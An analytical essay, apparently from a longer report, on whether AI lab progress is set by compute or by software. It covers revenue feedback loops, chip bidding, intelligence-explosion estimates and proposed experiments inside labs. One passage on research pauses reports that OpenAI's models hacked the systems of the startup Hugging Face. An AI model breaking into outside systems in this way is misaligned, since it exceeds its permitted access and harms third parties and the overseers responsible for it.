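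So far, revenue has followed model quality more than the number of chips a lab has. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI, which had more compute at the end of 2025, went from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. These figures somewhat overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, the loop helped a smaller lab overtake a larger one instead of helping the leader pull further ahead.

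The loop can also weaken when a model disappoints. Anthropic's revenue grew almost 150% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 45% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to OpenAI's, though he expects growth to pick up again. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation. If so, Anthropic could struggle to pay for the compute it has already committed to.

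Lenders can also help a rival with less revenue keep up, as they did by financing Anthropic's data centres and chips. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, which arranged the chip financing, plan to extend it to more than 20 gigawatts of computing for several labs, including OpenAI, through 2028.

### Outbidding rivals for chips

When chips are scarce, a lab that rents more of them leaves fewer for its rivals, and its bids raise the price for everyone.

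Suppose a chip serving customers earns the leader $6 an hour and a rival with a weaker model $3. If the rent on each chip rises from $2 to $4 an hour, the rival loses $1 an hour per chip while the leader still makes $2. The rival gives up chips and the leader rents them, much as Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from a company whose own lab had less use for it.

For the lead to compound, the additional chips have to widen the gap between the labs' earnings per chip. They will if the leader trains a better model on them and customers pay more for it. If the leader mainly uses them for less valuable work, its earnings per chip fall until outbidding the rival is no longer profitable. The rival must also depend on the same rental market. A lab whose parent owns chips, or whose investors will cover its losses, can keep its supply for years even if the rental price rises above what it earns per chip.

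The leader's spending on compute may also strengthen its competitors. By Kahawatungu's count, the compute contracts named in Anthropic's prospectus total roughly $637 billion, including contracts with its competitors Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. If Anthropic outbids OpenAI for Google's chips, it weakens OpenAI but helps pay for Google's data centres.

RAND, an American research organisation, models a similar process between competing blocs rather than companies. In some of its scenarios, widespread use of AI generates returns that pay for more investment, and early advantages compound. RAND also finds conditions under which the competitors converge, and stresses that many key factors are deeply uncertain.

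### Using the best model before anyone else

A lab can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model works, while outsiders wait for its release. How much the lab gains depends on how long it has the model to itself and how much better the model is than the best one its rivals can use, including their own unreleased models.

Suppose the leader's unreleased model makes its research 20% faster than its rival's for two months, and this happens three times a year. The leader gains 0.4 months of progress each time, or 1.2 months a year. If the model made research three times as fast, the leader would gain four months each time, or 12 months a year.

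Anthropic told investors that it benefits from such a loop, writing, "We believe the compute we devote to internal usage compounds these gains" (quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). The value of this usage at customer prices grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and since April it has exceeded what the company pays its staff, excluding shares. Engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions.

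These figures come from a prospectus, which is meant to sell shares, and they measure how much AI Anthropic uses and how much code it produces, not how much faster its research goes. If research had sped up by anything like 45 times, OpenAI could hardly have stayed within a few months of Anthropic.

Private use compounds only if research productivity rises by more than about 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Their model implies that the same threshold applies to the gap between two labs that have equal compute and staff and learn nothing from each other. Below it, the gap in ability narrows because the trailing lab still has easier improvements to find and so improves its software faster. Above it, the leader's better AI outweighs this disadvantage and the gap widens. The estimated productivity gain so far is about 9%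 per point, which implies that early access to better models was not yet enough to widen a lead without other feedback loops.

The lab also has to keep the model to itself, because competitors could use a released model to build a better one, the problem Whitfill raised. But it then gives up the revenue the model would have brought in, and the chips that run the model for internal research can't serve paying customers. Strengthening this loop therefore weakens the one that pays for the lab's compute.

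### How much progress could fit into a year

The worked example assumed a sixfold speed-up. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how fast a lab might progress once AI can do all of its research. They assume that the lab replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which increases research work 900-fold, and that its compute stays fixed from then on.

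They assume that software and hardware have recently contributed equally to AI progress. If hardware is fixed, making three years of ordinary AI progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. They ran many simulations, drawing inputs at random from the ranges in the table.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
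| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The next table shows how often the simulated lab made at least the stated amount of progress.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
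| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to about 60% and 20%. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in the past, and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically different approach to AI. At three times the past pace, one year would bring about as much progress as the three years between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

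Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up using several rough methods. In one, an economic model gives research work and experiment compute equal weight. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only another 2.8, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The combined speed-up is about 15. Surveys of AI researchers implied a speed-up between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

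The value of r required more judgement. They began with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and doubled it because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. They raised the result to 4 to include improvements after pre-training. They then lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because good ideas would become scarcer. Lowering r by a further sixth would bring it to 1, where progress stops accelerating.

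Davidson and Houlden's two-fifths deduction may be too small for a lab with fixed hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that scale-dependent innovations might account for much of the measured gain in software efficiency, and such a lab might have to give up that part of the gain.

Their model also sets the elasticity of substitution between research work and compute at 1, which rules out a ceiling on research speed. With the ceiling of 5.7 discussed earlier, software could not advance by six years in one year, and overall progress would fall just short of three years. The model includes no pauses for people to understand what is happening, check that it is safe or assess the legal risks. However, the lab would probably keep adding compute, which would speed up progress.

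Davidson and Houlden call the work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. The distance to the limits of software is especially uncertain, since they estimated it partly by guessing how far AI could surpass the efficiency of human learning. They tried two variants, one that allows time for training new models and one in which research speeds up gradually, and the results barely changed. But both variants keep most of the same assumptions, so the similar results give those numbers only limited support.

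The estimates describe one lab's speed, so its lead over a rival has to be worked out from them. With every input at its median, the formula gives about 3.2 years of ordinary progress in the first year. Progress is fastest around the third month and then slows as software approaches its limits. A rival that follows the same path three months later would be about 13 months of ordinary progress behind when its own research sped up. By the end of the leader's first year, the gap would shrink to about five months. In this typical case the leader has a large advantage for part of a year, and this advantage lasts longer only if the leader uses that time to hold the rival back.

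### What works against a growing lead

Large leads have closed before. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on when such leads last, notes that other countries caught up with Britain's industrial lead because the underlying conditions favoured convergence. Several conditions in the AI industry also favour convergence, whether or not compute is scarce.

Many customers don't want to depend on one lab. Axios reported in April 2026 that corporate IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any single one of the models, and that several Wall Street banks were focused on giving employees more than one model. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, expanded access to OpenAI's models on its cloud platform. If there were only two labs and every customer gave the weaker one a third of its spending, the leader could earn at most twice as much as its rival, however good its model was. But customers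 without long commitments can also switch quickly to a new leader, as many did when Anthropic's programming tool became popular.

A rich parent company can pay for compute even when its lab's models sell poorly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) warned that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. That is about nine times what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, although some of Google's new capacity will serve cloud customers. Such funding doesn't guarantee a good model, as Meta's results show, but it makes a rival very hard to drive out by outbidding it for compute.

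Staff who leave take the leader's methods with them. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so many more people now know how the company works. However, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that early success also attracts recruits. A leader may therefore gain more knowledge from its rivals than it loses to them.

Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics and regulation could substantially slow AI deployment even if the technology allowed a self-sustaining acceleration. This would narrow a lead only if it slowed the leader more than its rivals. A rule that applies above a certain capability level affects the leader first, but a rival that later faces the same review will lose the same amount of time, unless the regulator has learned to review such systems faster by then. A limit on new data centres would apply to everyone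 and would tend to preserve existing differences in compute.

A leader can also delay itself, as labs did in 2026 when they paused some of their work for safety reasons. Suppose the leader in the opening example spends two and a half months checking its new system before using it, and makes no other progress meanwhile. When the rival finishes its own system, the leader has had only two weeks at the higher speed and is still three months of ordinary progress ahead. If the rival skips the checks, it can reach the leader's current level in two weeks.

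That prospect gives a leader a strong reason not to wait unless its rivals do too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. An independent trust can elect most of its directors. But according to Mowshowitz, the filing makes clear that Anthropic won't slow down unilaterally and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

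## What observations would show whether compute sets the pace

In March 2026 the best models from four American companies were nearly level on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives Anthropic 1,503 points, xAI (now SpaceXAI) 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The points work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means people should prefer its model in only about 53% of comparisons between the two.

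A small gap between labs fits compute-limited progress, because labs with similar amounts of compute would then improve at similar speeds. It also fits software-led progress if labs copy one another quickly enough. A large lead would be just as hard to interpret, since a lab could get one through better software or by buying most of the chips. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to see how progress responds when compute and research work change separately, but in the past the two have mostly grown together.

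The table describes five such situations and what to expect in each if progress is purely of one kind. Real progress could be a mixture, and the mixture could change as AI takes over more of the research.

| Observation | If progress is compute-limited | If progress is software-led |
|---|---|---|
| Research work rises sharply while compute grows at its usual rate | Models improve at about the old pace, or speed up once and then level off | Models improve faster and faster |
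| One lab's compute jumps relative to its rivals' | The lab moves up, after a delay, by about as much as the extra compute is worth | The lab gains something, but rivals with better software can stay ahead without a jump |
| A lab stops work for months and then restarts | Its lag shrinks as new chips arrive | Its lag stays as long as the pause, unless it copies others |
| A trial varies compute and AI assistance separately | Extra AI researchers soon stop helping unless they also get more compute | Extra AI researchers keep helping on the same compute |
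| A group works for years with a fixed amount of compute | Gains in software efficiency dwindle, especially in large training runs | Gains continue or speed up in small and large runs |

### More research work with the usual growth in compute

In 2026, AI began doing a great deal of extra research work at Anthropic. The company rates its work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person in the loop). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading the work, AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI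 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

The quality of the work also seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well Claude models and human researchers choose the next step in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

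If a shortage of research work has been holding progress back, models should start to improve faster. How much faster follows from the 6.5 ECI points that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to each e-fold rise in effective compute:

yearly gain in points = 6.5 × [ln(software growth) + ln(training compute growth)]

With software efficiency tripling and training compute quadrupling each year, the calculated annual gain is about 16 points, close to the 14 or 15 that the best models have gained. If software progress became twice as fast, efficiency would grow ninefold a year and the gain would be about 23 points.

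That difference would be hard to see at first. After six months, the faster trend would be less than four points ahead of the slower one, while Epoch AI's 90% range for a single model, Claude Fable 5, is 6.5 points wide. A year or more of results from several labs would be much more convincing. A bigger acceleration would show up sooner. In a 2025 forecasting study by METR, experts gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave an 8% chance. Growth that fast would mean a gain of about 48 ECI points a year.

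So far the trend has not visibly changed, and the best score rose by less than one point between April and August 2026. But most of the research behind those models probably took place before Claude led much of Anthropic's work, so models released in 2027 will be a better test.

If the trend stays flat even then, compute may still not be the reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A lab could identify its bottleneck by recording how long new code waits for a reviewer and how long experiments wait for chips.

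The ECI might also fail to show an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. AI could improve rapidly at narrow capabilities but only a little at broad ones, and an index that averages many skills would then understate how fast AI research was speeding up.

Yearly gains that were well above 15 points and kept increasing would be strong evidence for software-led progress, if they came from labs whose compute grew no faster than before. A single speedup would not be enough, because a lab can speed up once and still reach a limit.

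### A jump in one lab's compute

Labs' compute grows so quickly that a jump is hard to recognise. A lab whose compute grows fourfold a year doubles it every six months. After renting chips to Anthropic, SpaceXAI had about 1.8 times as much compute in mid-2026 as at the end of 2025, which is slightly less growth than a typical leading lab would have had. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 came closer to a real jump, but it was worth only about a month of progress, or a little over one point on the ECI, and Anthropic rented the chips when it could not serve its customers reliably.

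A useful case would need a larger change in compute. If a lab's compute tripled relative to its rivals' and effective compute was growing 12-fold a year, the lab should gain a little over five months on them, or between six and seven points. The gain would come late because the lab would first have to install the chips, run experiments, train a new model for perhaps three months and then test it. An improvement in the first few weeks would probably have some other cause.

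Data centre delays and cancellations that have nothing to do with a lab's models are better evidence of whether compute sets the pace than a comparison of labs' compute with their scores. Compute and scores can rise together because good models bring in the money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If a lab had been counting on one of those sites, its results over the next year or two would help show how much the lost compute affected its progress.

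Another test may come in 2027, when SpaceX will be able to cancel its contracts with Anthropic at 90 days' notice. But SpaceX might cancel because Anthropic was pulling ahead, in which case the timing would depend on the race. The tighter limits on Chinese labs' access to chips in 2026 are flawed evidence for a different reason, which is that they coincided with American labs' measures against distillation.

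If compute sets the pace, labs whose chips arrive late should fall behind by roughly as much progress as the missing compute would have given them, and recover after they get it. If threefold differences in compute that last a year barely affect labs' positions, something else probably matters more. One lab's disappointing results would prove little. Meta's weak models show that compute is not sufficient, but they don't show that Anthropic could have managed without its chips.

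### A stop and a restart

Suppose a lab stops all research and training for two months while its chip fleet keeps growing fourfold a year. If progress depends on the total chip time the lab has used so far, then by the end of the pause it has used about 21% less than it would have without stopping. A year later, the total has grown so much that the missing chip time is about 5% of it, and the lab's lag has shrunk from two months to about two weeks.

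If progress instead depends only on how good the lab's own AI researchers are, the lab resumes where it stopped and stays two months behind. If progress accelerates, that two-month lag becomes a wider gap in ability. These predictions resemble the two models of a pause that Zach Stein-Perlman described, one with full catch-up and one without.

Real pauses are hard to interpret. The lab may keep experimenting while it stops some training runs, or it may learn from rivals that carried on. In both cases it could recover quickly even if progress was driven mainly by software. If the rivals pause too, nobody can tell from the labs' relative positions how much the pause slowed progress.

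Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of the startup Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that the company had paused reinforcement-learning training for deployment for two weeks. Even if OpenAI had stopped everything, two weeks of progress is only about 0.6 points on the ECI, far less than the uncertainty in one model's score.

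Later rankings don't show how far the pause set OpenAI back either. In November OpenAI was roughly six weeks behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis's index, but Anthropic might have been ahead anyway, and OpenAI was not the only lab to pause some of its work that year. Google made up several months in the autumn, and a rival's two-week pause could explain very little of that.

A pause would be much better evidence if it lasted several months and covered experiments as well as training. The lab would also have to publish its internal models' scores from before and after the pause, with a record of how it used its chips in the meantime.

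### Randomised trials inside labs

Because natural interruptions are so messy, several researchers have suggested deliberate experiments. Whitfill and Wu, whose two estimates of σ (the elasticity of substitution) pointed in opposite directions, plan to measure it with randomised trials. Randomisation would remove a weakness in their data on labs' spending. If researchers became better at using compute, for example, labs might raise their pay and also give each of them more chips. It would then look as though labs were replacing expensive researchers with chips.

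Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. In the simplest version, one team would get more AI agents, another more compute, a third both, and a fourth neither. If compute is the bottleneck, the agents should help much more with extra compute than without it.

Such a trial has to vary the inputs by a lot. If research work and compute have equal weight in the formula for research output, doubling the research work makes progress 1.38 times as fast with a σ of 0.71 and 1.41 times as fast with a σ of 1, a difference too small to detect in any realistic trial. With 100 times the research work, the figures are 3.9 and 10. A lab couldn't give a team 100 times as many people, but it could provide that many more AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI labour because it is cheaper than human labour, but the ability to vary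 the amount of labour more widely may be the bigger advantage.

A lab could also cut some teams' compute and measure how much their work slows. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests giving researchers random compute budgets, which would allow this comparison. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of their usual compute would work about 2.5 times slower. Ho and Whitfill guess from labs' spending that compute has about two-thirds of the weight in research. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, is 1, the same cut would make researchers 10^0.67, or about 4.7, times slower. A trial with enough teams could distinguish between these guesses, and it would free chips for other work.

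Deciding what counts as progress would be harder. Teams with little compute may report improvements that disappear in larger models, so the lab would have to retest them at scale. Teams in the same company also share ideas, so if a team with few chips learns from one with many, the trial will understate how much compute mattered.

A trial of a few weeks would also make compute look more essential than it is in the long run, because researchers who suddenly lose most of their chips need months to find ways of working without them. Davidson raised the same short-run problem about estimates from factories.

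The easiest approach is to survey managers. Cunningham and colleagues would ask them how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers have probably thought about this when setting budgets. But their answers would be guesses about small changes, and such guesses are the least useful for judging what happens when research work grows a thousandfold.

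Ho and Whitfill also mention using existing records to see whether software advances come mostly from labs with a lot of compute or from the same few researchers. But the best researchers tend to go to those labs, so the records may not separate the effect of compute from the effect of talent.

One reader of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research. The reader would rather study what keeps AI from doing the real tasks involved, such as how much data it needs to learn something new and how well it handles unfamiliar problems. Those studies would help forecast how much research work AI will supply, but they would not show how much that work is worth when chips are scarce.

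### Software efficiency at fixed compute

A lab could measure software progress directly by training a model each year on the same amount of compute, using the best methods available, and working out how much compute the old methods would need to match the new model. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually instead treat software progress as whatever growth in capability they can't attribute to compute. Any error in the compute estimates therefore ends up in the software estimate.

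Estimates of software progress can be much less reliable when they compare models from different labs. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that if this were a month of software progress, the yearly rate would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold. Differences in the labs' methods and data more likely explain the gap.

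Epoch AI also gives an example closer to a fixed-compute test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The rise in MMLU scores with compute among OpenAI's models implies that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a smaller and older model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

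Small and large training runs may have improved at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite MIT FutureTech's estimates that pre-training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier, which compound to 11-fold and 244-fold over six years. The small-scale estimate doesn't fit easily with the GPT-2 result, since 1.5-fold a year would give only a 17-fold gain over seven years. The GPT-2 target may not count as small in MIT FutureTech's sense, and MIT FutureTech tested only some of the methods that labs have adopted.

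A fixed-compute test also has to count the compute used to produce the training data. DistilBERT, a distilled model, kept 97% of the original BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. A lab that left out the compute used to train BERT would report an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. But it could not have trained DistilBERT that way without BERT, so the gain is weak evidence of how far a lab could get with a small amount of compute alone.

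All of these comparisons hold the size of the tested model's training run fixed, or nearly so, but the labs that discovered the methods had more experiment compute every year. A proper test would give a research group a fixed stock of chips for several years and let it use as many AI researchers as it could run on them. The group would have to work without new ideas from outside, since otherwise the result would also depend on other labs' compute. If software efficiency kept rising as fast as before, or faster, progress would be software-led, at least for that group.

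Small training runs are not enough for this test. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, reasoning training is very valuable in large models but would probably have been a waste of time on one as small as GPT-2.

Testing at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it. A lab could train its next model twice, once with its current methods and once with those of a year earlier, but the second run would occupy chips for months and produce nothing the lab could sell. Tests at several smaller sizes would use less compute and could show whether the gains from newer methods grow steadily with scale, though estimates for the largest models would still be extrapolations.

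### What only the labs can supply

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the available information depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by those companies.

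One missing number would be especially useful. It is the share of a lab's research budget that pays for running AI researchers, for which Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data. In their model

gain in research effort per ECI point = γ × share of budget spent running AI researchers

where γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with running more copies. Older studies put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, and AI progress needs a gain of about 0.15 per point to sustain its own acceleration. If γ is 0.3, the lab would have to spend half of its research budget on AI researchers to reach that level. If it is 0.15, even the whole budget would be barely enough. A published share of 10% would therefore be evidence against a self-sustaining loop, although the model assumes that labs divide their money efficiently and the estimates of γ are out of date.

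OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute that runs coding models rose 100-fold, but it has not released the share itself. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. It could have ended at 5% or 50%, which would have very different implications.

Labs could also publish how much compute they use for experiments in each area and have used to train each model since 2024, and what share of their technical advances came from AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. If that share rose while a lab's pace of progress stayed the same, the lab would be paying for a lot of automation that had not yet sped up its research.

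Figures that labs choose to publish often measure activity instead of progress. Anthropic compiled its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and it notes that its own models did the rating. The index measures who does the work but not how much that work improves the model. A lab could raise its score by giving Claude many routine tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

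Measures of how much AI raises productivity can also disagree widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in the lines of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That is twice the productivity gain the engineers themselves reported. Technical workers more generally reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey. A study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI made them less productive.

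Surveys are a weak basis for deciding whether research has sped up, even if everyone answers honestly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an Anthropic risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. The review also says Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. The absence of AL5 work at Anthropic is therefore not good evidence that research has not sped up.

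Companies also have reasons to overstate their figures to impress investors or understate them to avoid regulation. Outside checks would help. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to its employees' access. The evaluators could compare the index with records of how the company used its chips, and check whether more AI-led work was followed by faster gains in unreleased models.
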